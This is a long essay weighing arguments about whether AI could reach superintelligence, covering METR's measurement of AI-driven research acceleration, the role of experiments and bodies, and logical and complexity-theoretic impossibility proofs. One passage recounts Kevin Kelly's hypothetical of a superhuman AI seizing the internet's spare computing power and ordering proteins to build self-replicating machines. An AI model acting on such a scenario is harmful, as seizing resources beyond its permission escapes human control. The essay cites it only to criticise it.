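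### How fast the companies are moving

The best evidence from inside a company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing researchers and examining data on unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the main finding that, since October 2025, the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At the earlier rate, that year's progress would have taken about two years.

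METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, though with a lot of uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If that is right, Anthropic would have progressed at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI, instead of about 1.9 times. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

The measurement depends on METR's choice of method. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable choices gave results from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old rate, and that including other developers' models gave 1.4. The benchmarks cover tasks that are easy to check, so they may exaggerate the improvement. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi accepts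 that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump and otherwise no change of pace, but thinks the unreleased models rule out that reading.

Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the details could help other developers speed up. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) includes a response from Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, who agrees with many of the conclusions but says it is hard to know exactly how much AI speeds up research at the company.

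METR's findings give some support to Thorstad's point about bottlenecks. Anthropic's employees estimated that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, yet the company's progress only doubled. METR considers such estimates very weak evidence, partly because a gain for one person does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. It saw no major bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but its view changed several times during the assessment and it is not confident in this conclusion.

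An explosion would also require the pace to keep rising as the models improved, so a doubled pace is not enough by itself. A single new method can produce a one-off increase. Epoch AI found an earlier acceleration on several measures that seems to have coincided with the release of the first reasoning models in 2024. It cautions that progress may have sped up less on tasks that are harder to check.

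Google DeepMind reported in October that it had found no significant acceleration in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. But in late November Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, The News International reported. A remark in an interview is weaker evidence than a measured trend. Both could also be true, since AI can do a large share of the work needed to maintain the usual rate of progress without increasing it.

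AI is probably speeding up AI research in at least one leading company, and the effect is no longer small. It is still unclear whether the speed-up will reinforce itself, because the published estimates of λ and β are too uncertain to show which is larger.

### Superintelligence without an explosion

Even if Thorstad is right that there will be no explosion, superintelligence could arrive gradually. In the growth model, progress slows as ideas get harder to find, but it never stops. With β at 1, capability still grows a thousandfold in 30 years. The logarithmic model from Princeton has no upper limit either. Thorstad says his objections do not make an explosion physically impossible. He aims them at machines that exceed people by orders of magnitude, which is much more than Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires.

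People can also keep improving AI themselves. Before December 2025, the efficiency that Jaffe and Sherburn measured was doubling every 14 months. If it went back to that slower pace and stayed there, a model that now matches the best experts would be ten times as efficient in just under four years. This would not make it superintelligent, since choosing experiments is only one ability, but progress can go far without accelerating.

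A hard limit on progress would prevent superintelligence only if the limit were low. One reader of Hoel's newsletter points out that machines can be far faster than people even though none can travel faster than light. *Don't Fear the Reaper* argues that better algorithms can improve a machine only up to a certain point, but a commenter objects that such a limit hardly matters if it is far above human ability. A critic who wants to rule out superintelligence, and not just an intelligence explosion, therefore has to explain why progress would stop near the level of the best people. Diminishing returns do not explain this, because nothing about them implies that progress would stop at the human level in particular.

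## Whether knowledge requires experiments, a body or life

A machine could also fall short of superintelligence because it cannot work out some facts by thinking alone. Some critics claim only that knowledge of the world requires experiments. Others argue that intelligence needs a body, or that only a living thing can have goals and tell what matters.

### Thinking without experiments

"No human ever gained deep knowledge merely through reading," Benzon wrote in *What's it mean, minds are built from the inside?* People also have to build things, talk with others and carry out experiments. Even a historian of ancient Rome, who cannot experiment on Romans, knows a good deal about people from living among them. Benzon is probably right about human beings, but besides reading, AI agents now run programs and look at the results, and some direct laboratory equipment.

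Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. In *Thinkism* (2008), a post on his blog The Technium, he attacks a scenario in which a new superhuman AI takes over the internet's spare computing power within hours. The AI then solves the protein folding problem in a few more hours and orders proteins from online laboratories. Two days later, it receives the ingredients of a tiny machine that can build more advanced ones.

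Kelly expected little to happen the day after a superintelligent AI appeared. He argued that nobody can find out how cells age just by reading about them, because the necessary data does not exist yet and the experiments that would produce it take days, months or years. Even physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

In 2008 he thought people could probably build a machine smarter than themselves, perhaps well before 2045. He objected only to the idea that everything else would follow at once. His later doubts about superhuman AI rest mostly on his view of what intelligence is.

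One step of the scenario has since largely happened. The protein folding problem is to predict the shape a protein folds into from its chain of amino acids. In a blind test in 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted about two-thirds of the shapes roughly as accurately as laboratory methods can measure them. It had learned from about 170,000 shapes that biologists had measured over five decades, and it did no experiments of its own. Kelly was right that experiments were indispensable, but he underestimated how much a machine could learn from past ones.

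Designing a new protein from old data is harder. In November 2026 OpenAI described how GPT-6.2 designed small proteins to bind to five targets, some of them involved in cancer or immune disease. GPT-6.2 wrote code that generated the shapes, and a specialised model suggested chains of amino acids that would fold into them. Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026) reports that 35 of 322 designs (10.9%) bound to their targets in the laboratory. One target accounted for 18 of these successes and another for only one.

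A chain of 60 amino acids can have about 10⁷⁸ different sequences, and almost none of them would bind to a given target, so getting one design in nine right is impressive. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* acknowledges that specialised models helped choose the candidates. But nobody knew which designs would work until a laboratory made and tested them. UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of its protein designs bound to targets* reports that some scientists also suspect such results partly reproduce training data. As evidence against this, OpenAI cites two sequences that the model proposed for the same new shape, which differed in 44 places and both showed signs of binding.

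Anthropic reported success rates of 22% to 35% for protein binders designed by its model Claude, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders, and beat human experts*. Anthropic considers 10% to 15% typical in the field. Two outside firms made and tested the proteins, which still takes weeks.

A better designer needs fewer tests but may not get an answer any sooner. If 11% of designs work, a laboratory has to test about 20 for a 90% chance of finding one that works, since 1 − 0.89²⁰ is about 0.9. If 30% work, seven tests are enough. But a laboratory can test 20 designs at the same time, so it waits several weeks either way.

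There is also a mathematical limit on how far thinking can replace experiments. Suppose that exactly one of 1,000 equally likely hypotheses is true, and that every experiment gives a yes or a no. Testing the hypotheses one at a time takes about 500 experiments on average, but ten are enough if each experiment splits the remaining hypotheses in half, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. No researcher, however intelligent, can get the average below log₂ 1,000, or about 9.97. Real experiments seldom divide the possibilities so neatly, but *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) recommends choosing them on a similar principle, by weighing how plausible an idea is, what a test costs and how much the result would reduce uncertainty.

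Simulations can replace some experiments. In a later post, *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, Kelly objects that a simulation can run faster than the real thing only by leaving something out, and that a complete simulation of a human body would run more slowly than the body. This is probably true, but leaving things out is often harmless. Astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead while ignoring almost everything about the Moon except its motion. But biologists often do not know which details of a cell they can ignore, and they need experiments to find out.

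### Fast and slow feedback

In *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, the Bloomberg columnist Gautam Mukunda (2026) argues more broadly that the power of intelligence is unlikely to keep climbing, because people apply it first where feedback is fastest and it is worth less on the problems that remain. Mukunda points out that AI has transformed programming, mathematics and weather forecasting, which have plenty of data and quick results that are clearly right or wrong. Cancer research is different because living systems take years to respond.

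His main historical example is the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb. The historian Alex Wellerstein calculated that Los Alamos, the laboratory where the famous physicists worked, accounted for 4% of the project's cost of almost $2 billion. The plants that produced uranium and plutonium accounted for 80%.

The figures illustrate that even a brilliant design is useless without materials. But they don't measure how much intelligence contributed, since scientists and engineers also had to invent the processes that the plants used. They also concern what people can do with knowledge, not how intelligent anyone can be, since a lack of plutonium wouldn't have made the physicists less intelligent.

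Another of Mukunda's examples weakens his argument. The Wright brothers beat Samuel Langley, a better-funded rival, to powered flight partly because they had tested as many as 200 wing shapes in a wind tunnel. A wind tunnel lets an engineer learn about a wing without building a full-size aircraft and crashing it. People can therefore get feedback faster by inventing better ways to test their ideas, and machines might become better at this too. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) suggests that AI could find suitable patients for clinical trials more quickly. Doctors would still have to wait to see whether the patients lived longer.

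Scientists already have more ideas than they can test. In *AI in Science* (2026), Codreanu, Imas and colleagues surveyed 637 scientists, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. Peter Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages, such as physical experiments. The scientists came from online panels, so frequent users of AI may be overrepresented. A longer backlog also need not slow progress, because a laboratory with more hypotheses may be able to pick better ones to test.

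Automated laboratories can shorten the wait in some fields. The newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat describes PoLARIS, a system that ran 120 experiments in 12 hours to make a lead-free nanomaterial brighter. It made each sample in a tiny droplet, measured its optical properties, and used the result to choose the next recipe. At Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, software proposed 1,933 hypotheses about yeast and amino acids, and robots did much of the testing for some of them. People still handled some physical tasks and set the limits of the research, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments, run them and learn*.

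These systems are still limited. The robot in one of them, AutoLabs, could fully carry out only two of five test experiments, according to R&D World's *PNNL's self-correcting AI AutoLabs still needs an expert in the loop*. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that the experiments laboratories can automate are mostly some of those in chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder. Even with robots, a study of aging in mice has to wait for the mice to age.

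Kelly and Mukunda are right that slow experiments will delay much of what people hope for from AI, but the delay mostly affects how fast a machine learns and acts. Bostrom's definition compares a machine with the best people, who have to wait for the same experiments. If a machine learned twice as much from every cancer trial as the best oncologists, it would be better at oncology than they are, even if a cure took another thirty years.

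Slow feedback can also limit ability where skill comes mainly from practice, as in school reform, and a machine might take a long time to become much better than people at such work. But neither man's argument implies that it never could.

### Whether intelligence needs a body

The usual argument that knowledge requires a body is about how words get their meaning. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described a person trying to learn Chinese, as a first language, from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in other Chinese words. Every definition would lead to more symbols the person did not understand. Harnad called this the symbol grounding problem, and he concluded that at least some symbols must get their meaning from a connection to things in the world, through the senses.

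Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied the idea to language models in 2020. In their thought experiment, two people on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in the messages, and begins to impersonate one of the islanders. It manages small talk. Then a bear attacks the other islander, who asks how to make a weapon out of sticks. The octopus doesn't know what to suggest because it has never seen a bear or a stick.

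Some roboticists hold a similar view today. Brown University's *Elephants Don't Write Sonnets* (2026) compares language models to very sophisticated calculators for words and argues that language without a body is not a sufficient test of intelligence.

Models trained only on text learn some information about how things look and where they are, so text must contain some of that information. In 2021, Mostafa Abdou and colleagues compared how far apart colour words were inside language models with how different the colours look to people. The two measures matched to a significant degree, and the match was better for warm colours than for cool ones.

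Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found something similar for geography in 2023. When a model reads the name of a place, it produces a long list of numbers, h. Gurnee and Tegmark looked for a fixed list of weights w and a constant b such that

latitude ≈ w · h + b,

and did the same for longitude. They fitted the formula on some places and tested it on others. With the largest Llama 2 model, it accounted for about 90% of the variation in where places around the world are. The model had never seen a map, but millions of people had written about which towns are near each other, so their text contained much of the information.

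People can learn about appearances in this way too. Judy Kim and colleagues found in 2021 that adults blind from birth reason about colour much as sighted adults do. They know, for example, that two lemons are more likely to share a colour than two cars. Blind people have other senses, so this is not evidence that a mind can do without a body.

Text also leaves out a lot. Qihui Xu and colleagues (2025) had language models rate about 4,400 words on scales that people had already used, such as how pleasant a thing is or how much it involves the hands. The models' ratings were closest to people's on features that have little to do with the senses, further off on sensory features, and furthest off on movement features. Models that had also learned from images did better on visual features. This suggests the gap comes from missing data, which developers can supply by adding pictures, video or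 measurements of touch.

The octopus is therefore a poor guide to what language models can do. The two islanders it listened to never discussed bears, but people have written a great deal about bears and sticks, and a modern chatbot can give sensible advice about both. Bender and Koller were mainly asking whether a model understands what its words mean. Even if they are right that it does not, the lack of a body would not stop it from giving better answers than people do.

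If some abilities do require a body, engineers can build one, though robots seem to learn much less easily than language models. In April 2025 the American company Physical Intelligence described π0.5, a model that controlled two-armed robots on wheels as they tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. It often made mistakes. One difficulty is that there is far less recorded physical work than written text. Open X-Embodiment, a well-known collection from 2023, contains about a million recordings of robots attempting tasks, while language models train on trillions of words.

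This shortage matters less for superintelligence than for household robots. Bostrom's definition concerns intellectual work, so a machine that can't fold a shirt could still be the world's best physicist. People could carry out its physical experiments, as OpenAI's partner Onava did when it tested GPT-6.2's proteins.

### Whether only living things can have goals

A bacterium takes in food and turns it into enzymes, the molecules that drive its chemistry. The enzymes build the membrane around the cell, which keeps them from drifting apart. The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela called this autopoiesis, or self-production, in the 1970s. If the whole process stops, the bacterium dies and decays, whereas a computer can be switched off for a year and then start up again.

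In *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (2022), Andrea Roli, Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman argue that this difference puts true AGI out of reach for AI based on algorithms. Jaeger and four colleagues developed the argument further in *Naturalizing Relevance Realization* (2024). Put together, it goes roughly like this:

1. A living thing has to keep producing itself or it will cease to exist.
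2. So some things are good or bad for it, which gives it goals of its own.
3. Because it has goals, it can pick out what is relevant in a world with unlimited detail, and can notice new uses for things.
4. An algorithm works only with goals and possibilities that somebody defined in advance, and nobody can list every possible use of an object.
5. So an algorithm cannot pick out what is relevant as a living thing does.
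6. General intelligence depends on this ability, so no algorithm can have it.

Kauffman's favourite examples of the fourth step are ordinary objects. An engine block belongs in a car, but it can also serve as a paperweight, and its sharp corner can crack a coconut. No one can deduce from its use as a paperweight that it can crack a coconut, and no list of uses would ever be complete.

Working out what is relevant has been a problem for AI. The philosopher Daniel Dennett illustrated this in 1984 with an imaginary robot that has to rescue its battery from a room with a bomb. The robot starts to deduce everything that would follow from pulling out the wagon that holds the battery, including that the walls would stay the same colour, and the bomb goes off before it finishes.

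The fourth step is true of a program that chooses from a list of uses, but a language model does not need a list. Its designers fix a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000 words and parts of words, which can form 10⁵⁰ different sequences of ten. Some of those sequences describe uses for an engine block that nobody has thought of, so the designers did not define those uses in advance.

A critic could answer that the model still has to recognise which of these uses are good. Sometimes it can, as OpenAI's model did with the number systems it used against Erdős's unit distance conjecture. Jaeger and colleagues would probably reply that mathematics is a "small world", where the problem is already well defined, while living things have to cope with a large one. This is a fair point, and models did badly when METR asked them to design new evaluations. But the claim is then about how well machines do particular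 tasks, which people can test.

The argument about goals has a similar weakness. An AI system's goals are arguably borrowed, since people choose what it is for, but borrowed goals still make some facts relevant. A lawyer who does not care who wins can still see which documents matter to the case. OpenAI's staff gave its agents the goal of settling the Navier–Stokes problem, and the agents worked out many of the smaller goals themselves.

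Jaeger and colleagues also argue that no algorithm can completely capture how living things judge relevance. Even if they are right, a machine might judge relevance better by another method. People are not especially good at it, since they often overlook important things.

A computer might also simulate a living thing in enough detail to reproduce its behaviour. Defenders of the argument can reply that a simulated metabolism keeps nothing alive, much as the philosopher John Searle observed in 1980 that a simulated rainstorm leaves nobody drenched. But a proof from a simulated mathematician would be a real proof, so the simulation would have mathematical ability whatever else it lacked.

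Despite these replies, it may still be true that only living things really care about anything, and that nothing matters to a machine, whatever it achieves. But these are claims about agency and meaning, and Bostrom defined superintelligence by performance. He did not require it to be conscious, so a machine that cared about nothing could still qualify. The argument would rule out superintelligence only if having no goals of its own made a machine worse at intellectual work, and there is little evidence of that in the fields where machines are already strongest.

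The argument also doesn't apply to everything people might build. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman restrict it to algorithms, while Bostrom's definition allows for a superintelligence made of living brain tissue. In 2022 Brett Kagan and colleagues reported that about 800,000 living neurons, grown on a grid of electrodes, got better at the video game Pong. This is nowhere near intelligence, but it suggests that people might be able to engineer a superintelligence even if it had to be made of living cells.

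Benzon starts from a similar idea when he describes neurons as each trying to survive, but Jaeger and colleagues are concerned with the survival of whole organisms. A neuron's need for nutrients does not explain why a person wants to prove a theorem. Something else has to turn cells' needs into a person's interests. Benzon does not claim that only living cells could give rise to such interests.

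## Proofs that machines cannot match the human mind

Arguments about experiments, bodies and living cells depend on facts that later discoveries might overturn. A mathematical proof would be more secure, because building a better machine could not refute it. Several critics of AI believe they have such a proof, based on logic, the theory of computation or the mathematics of complex systems. But a proof establishes its conclusion only for the task it describes, and only if its premises are true.

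### Gödel's theorem

The Oxford philosopher John Lucas published the best-known argument of this kind in 1961. The mathematician and physicist Roger Penrose made it famous in two books, *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). Both men start from a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel proved in 1931.

The theorem is about formal systems, which consist of axioms and mechanical rules for deriving theorems from them. Because the rules are mechanical, a computer could print out a system's theorems one after another. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. Gödel showed that every consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic leaves some true statement about whole numbers unproved.

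Gödel gave every formula and every proof a number, which turns statements about proofs into statements about numbers. For any such system F, he could then construct a sentence G that is true exactly when F does not prove it. Suppose F did prove G. Checking a proof takes only arithmetic, so F could also prove that this proof exists, and so prove that G is false. F would then be inconsistent. So if F is consistent, it does not prove G, and G is therefore true.

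Lucas and Penrose build on this roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that a machine could establish exactly the mathematical truths that a certain mathematician can.
2. The machine follows fixed rules, so what it can establish is the set of theorems of some formal system F.
3. If F is consistent, it does not prove its own sentence G.
4. The mathematician, who has followed Gödel's reasoning, can see that G is true.
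5. So the mathematician can establish a truth that the machine cannot, which contradicts the supposition.
6. So no machine can match the mathematician.

Critics mostly dispute the fourth step. Gödel's reasoning shows only that G is true *if F is consistent*, and F can prove that much as well. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician has to know that F is consistent. But F is supposed to capture all of the mathematician's mathematical reasoning, and people do not know that their own reasoning is consistent. The logician Gottlob Frege, for example, spent years deriving arithmetic from laws that seemed obvious to him. In 1902, when his second volume was already at the printer, Bertrand Russell wrote to him that the laws led to a contradiction.

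People can be confident that some systems are consistent. Hardly any mathematician doubts that ordinary arithmetic is consistent, so mathematicians can accept its sentence G. But a computer can prove the same sentence in a stronger system, such as set theory. Turing pointed out in 1950 that a person who outdoes one machine in this way may not outdo them all, since another machine may be cleverer.

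People face a similar limit. The philosopher C. H. Whiteley offered the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". Everyone else can see that it is true, but Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it. Nobody would conclude from this that Lucas was less intelligent than his readers.

Lucas replied that people are not like inconsistent formal systems. In standard logic every statement follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent system proves that 2 + 2 = 5, whereas people withdraw a claim when they find that it conflicts with another. People do withdraw claims in this way, but programs can too. Language models contradict themselves fairly often without then asserting every statement. They are fallible reasoners, as people are, and Gödel's theorem does not limit which truths a fallible reasoner can state.

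Penrose tried to repair the argument in 1994 by considering only what mathematicians would accept after the most careful checking. Chalmers answered that this version still assumes people know their careful reasoning is sound. He argued that this assumption leads to a contradiction by itself, whether or not people are machines. Gödel was more cautious than Lucas or Penrose. He thought his theorem showed that either the human mind surpasses every machine or there are mathematical problems no human mind can ever solve.

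Penrose's view is also compatible with artificial minds. Guerzhoy (2026), of the University of Toronto, notes in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* that Penrose allows that thinking may be computation in some sense, though not the kind an ordinary computer performs. If the brain relies on physics that no computer can imitate, engineers who understood that physics might be able to use it in a new kind of machine.

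Even a sound version of the argument would not rule out superintelligence. It would show that a machine misses at least one truth that a person can see. For a system as complicated as a mathematician's brain, G would be far too long for anyone to read, and machines settled famous open problems in 2026 despite missing it. Bostrom's definition requires superiority in nearly every field, so a machine could miss some sentences like G and still qualify.

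### The theorem about learning to act like a person

A more recent argument concerns how long learning takes. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) grant that human thought may be a form of computation that a computer could reproduce in principle, but argue that machine learning cannot achieve this in practice. ScienceBlog's *Team claims human-level AI is impossible* quotes Olivia Guest as saying "we'd run out of natural resources long before we'd even get close".

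The paper imagines an engineer with every advantage. The engineer can collect as many examples as they like, each of which pairs a situation with something a person might do in it. The examples contain no errors, and the engineer may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. The examples come from a probability distribution, D, which determines how often each pair turns up. The engineer has to find a program A, small enough to fit in the available memory, such that

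Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n).

Here, s is a situation described in n bits, B is the set of possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of human-like behaviours in that situation. The fraction is the chance of picking a human-like behaviour at random. The margin ε(n) can shrink as situations become more complex, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n.

This is a very low standard. If two of eight possible behaviours are human-like, random guessing succeeds 25% of the time. If each situation is described in 1,000 bits and the program must beat guessing by 1/n, where n is the number of bits, it has to be right 25.1% of the time. The engineer's method only has to find such a program occasionally.

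Van Rooij and colleagues call the problem AI-by-Learning and argue that even this version is intractable, meaning that no method can solve it in polynomial time. A polynomial-time method takes a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. When n is 100, n³ is a million, while 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰.

Their proof uses an artificial puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. A solver can draw examples, each of which is a string of 0s and 1s with a label of 0 or 1. Either some small program predicts every label correctly, or no small program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The solver has to work out which. The proof then goes as follows:

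1. Suppose that a fast method for AI-by-Learning exists.
2. Give it the examples from a Perfect-vs-Chance puzzle, with the strings as "situations" and the labels as "behaviours".
3. Test the program it finds on new examples, repeat the process several times, and keep the best program.
4. If the best program clearly beats a coin toss, a perfect program exists. If it does not, there is almost certainly no perfect program.
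5. So the fast method would also solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly.
6. But Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable, so no fast method for AI-by-Learning exists.

The sixth step relies on a 2022 result by the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara, who showed that Perfect-vs-Chance is NP-hard. NP is the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, and P is the class of problems that computers can solve quickly. Quanta Magazine (2023) gives the example of sudoku, where checking a finished grid is easy but finding the solution seems to take a lot of trial and error. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP, so a fast method for solving any NP-hard problem would give a fast method for everything in NP.

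The theorem therefore depends on the assumption that some problems in NP have no fast solution, even by methods that make random choices and have a small chance of error. This is slightly stronger than assuming that P and NP are different. Most computer scientists believe both assumptions, but nobody has proved either.

### Whether human behaviour is one of the hard cases

Guerzhoy (2024) argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that this proof uses the letter D for two different things. D is introduced as the distribution of human behaviour, but the proof needs a method that works for every distribution a computer can sample quickly, because the method's examples come from an arbitrary puzzle. The proof shows that no fast method can learn all such distributions, but not that human behaviour is one of those that are hard to learn.

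Guerzhoy supports this objection by replacing "human behaviour" in the proof with "the labels in ImageNet", a large collection of labelled photographs. Every step stays the same, so the proof would show that no machine can learn to classify those photographs, but neural networks have done this since 2012. The same steps would even rule out learning the trivial task of telling whether an image is darker or lighter than average grey.

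Real photographs have a structure that makes them easier to learn from than arbitrary data, and engineers design networks to exploit it. Human behaviour is structured too; for example, a record of people's chess moves has to follow the rules of chess. Guerzhoy claims only that the proof does not account for this structure, not that the structure makes human behaviour learnable.

Guerzhoy relays van Rooij and colleagues' defence that D is not completely arbitrary, because the proof covers only distributions that a computer can sample quickly. But this restriction is weak, because it still allows behaviour that is mostly gibberish, and behaviour produced by a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles a message so thoroughly that nobody can predict the output without running the function.

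One could try to repair the proof by noting that people can compute such functions with pen and paper, so human behaviour includes hard cases. Guerzhoy replies that if the examples include the written working, the task may become much easier. If they leave out something essential, such as a secret key, the task is impossible but uninteresting, because other people could not predict the result either. A machine would therefore do no worse than a person.

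The 2024 paper's conclusions also go further than the theorem. Van Rooij and colleagues write that as situations become more complex, learning will necessarily take "an *astronomical* amount of resources". NP-hardness does not imply this, because it concerns how quickly the work grows in the hardest cases and does not determine how much work a problem of a given size needs. For example, a method that takes 1.0001ⁿ steps is exponential, but it takes only about 22,000 steps when n is 100,000.

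They also expect any AI that people build to be wrong in exponentially many situations, but that can be true of an excellent system. About 10³⁰¹ situations can be described in 1,000 bits, so a program that is right in 99% of them is still wrong in about 10²⁹⁹.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that existing systems fail even the low standard in their theorem, but some evidence suggests otherwise. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 words guesses the next word a person wrote far more often than one time in 100,000. The researchers could reply that this is an easy test, and they do argue that anyone who finds an AI very human-like has not tested it critically enough. Because the theorem is about how difficulty grows with the size of the problem, one result at one size cannot refute it, nor can the theorem rule out success in the situations people actually face.

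Guerzhoy adds in a 2026 paper that assuming P and NP differ may beg the question. If physical processes produced people, and no feasible physical process could produce anything with human-level language, then something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. He thinks it would be more reasonable to doubt the assumption. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that human-level minds are infeasible by any route, but it is less effective against the theorem itself, which is about learning from examples of human behaviour. Evolution did not produce people that way, so its success does not show that such learning is feasible.

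A superintelligence would not have to learn to act like a person. AlphaGo Zero, for example, played better than a network trained to imitate human players. Even if the theorem applied to real human behaviour, it would limit imitation, but a machine could still learn from a verifier.

Van Rooij and colleagues make a stronger case when they criticise people who call AGI inevitable. Nobody has proved that machine learning will produce AGI, and Guerzhoy agrees. If a proof that AGI is impossible fails, that does not show that AGI will happen.

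### What P versus NP implies about superintelligence

In a 2012 reply to Chalmers, the computer scientist Drew McDermott made a broader argument from P versus NP. If P and NP are different, some problems will remain out of reach however intelligent a machine becomes. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who wrote about the intelligence explosion for the organisation now called MIRI, replied that a machine could be far more intelligent than people without having fast solutions to all such problems.

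Their reply is convincing, because people face the same limit. The problem of finding the shortest route that visits every city on a list and returns to the start is NP-hard, and with 60 cities there are about 7 × 10⁷⁹ possible routes. Nobody can check them all, but good programs already solve such problems much better than any person. They find the shortest route through thousands of cities by ruling out most possibilities early, and they find nearly shortest routes through millions.

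McDermott's point is stronger when applied to an intelligence explosion. If a problem with n variables takes 2ⁿ steps, a computer a thousand times as fast can handle only about ten more variables in the same time. On such problems, huge gains in computing power bring small gains in ability unless someone finds a better method. It is unclear how many important problems are like this. The Computational Complexity blog post *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) observes that AI is already providing most of the practical benefits people would expect if P equalled NP, while encryption remains unbroken.

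Neither argument relies on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, so its refutation in October 2026 does not directly affect them, and it is still unknown whether P equals NP. The refutation removes one possible way to strengthen the claim about astronomical computing requirements, since the hypothesis implied that some NP problems take exponential time. But the new algorithm is too slow to make learning easier in practice. The refutation mainly shows that experts can be wrong about which problems are hard, which is a reason for some caution about conclusions that rest on unproved assumptions.

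Complexity theory identifies some real limits on neural networks. Computational Complexity (2026) explains in another post that a network typically has only about a hundred layers, so it cannot carry out every polynomial-time computation in one pass. This need not limit the whole system, because reasoning models work through many steps in writing, and agents can write and run a program.

### Complex systems that nobody can model

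The AI researcher Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith reject machine intelligence on different grounds in their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022, second edition 2025). They accept that the mind is entirely physical, but argue that it belongs to a class of systems that nobody can model adequately with mathematics.

They contrast complex systems with "logic systems", whose behaviour equations can capture. In *LLMs and practical knowledge*, Smith (2024) gives the solar system, a phone and a car as examples of logic systems. Complex systems include every organism, every family, the climate and the New York Stock Exchange. The Chernobyl power station was a logic system while it ran normally, and became a complex one when the power surge began on 26 April 1986. Such systems change over time, depend on their surroundings and have parts that affect one another. The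 argument is roughly this:

1. A computer can do only what some mathematical model describes.
2. Human intelligence comes from a complex system, and it operates in a world full of other complex systems.
3. Nobody can obtain a mathematical model that predicts how a complex system will behave.
4. So nobody can build a machine with human-level intelligence, or with more.

In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) support the third step with the idea of ergodicity. A process is ergodic if following one case for a long time gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. One person who rolls a die 6,000 times will get an average close to 3.5, and so will 6,000 people who roll a die once each. In symbols, an ergodic process X(t) satisfies

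(1/T) ∫₀ᵀ X(t) dt → E[X] as T grows,

where the left side is the average over time and E[X] is the average across all cases.

They borrow an example of a non-ergodic process from the physicist Ole Peters. Each round of a gamble multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average factor is (1.5 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.05, so expected wealth grows by 5% a round. But a player who wins once and loses once has 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 times the original wealth. The typical factor is therefore √0.9, or about 0.949 a round, a loss of about 5%.

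The gap becomes enormous over time. After 100 rounds, players who started with $100 have about $13,150 on average, while a player with 50 wins and 50 losses has about 52 cents. Only about 14% of players come out ahead, and a few extremely lucky ones account for most of the average, so the average is a very poor guide to what is likely to happen to any one player.

Landgrebe and Smith apply the idea to machine learning. Training reduces a model's average error on examples,

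(1/n) Σ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where f(xᵢ) is the model's answer to example i and yᵢ is the right answer. A low average promises good results later only if later cases come from the same distribution as the examples. Suppose a model learned to predict city traffic from data up to January 2020. Its predictions for that April would have been useless, because most people were at home. Landgrebe and Smith hold that human life is always like this, so no collection of examples can ever represent it adequately.

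They are right that good test results do not guarantee good performance in a changed world, but that does not mean performance will be bad. Most of what a person or machine learns from the past, such as grammar, arithmetic and the layout of a kitchen, stays useful.

Non-ergodic processes can also be easy to model. For the gamble, a few lines of arithmetic give the average, the typical result and the proportion of winners. Landgrebe and Smith answer that the gamble is too simple to generalise from, because real complex systems lack regular patterns. That may be true of some of the behaviour of such systems, but non-ergodicity does not establish it, and it is implausible for many of Smith's own examples, since the climate has seasons and people usually answer a greeting.

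### Approximation, simulation and benchmarks

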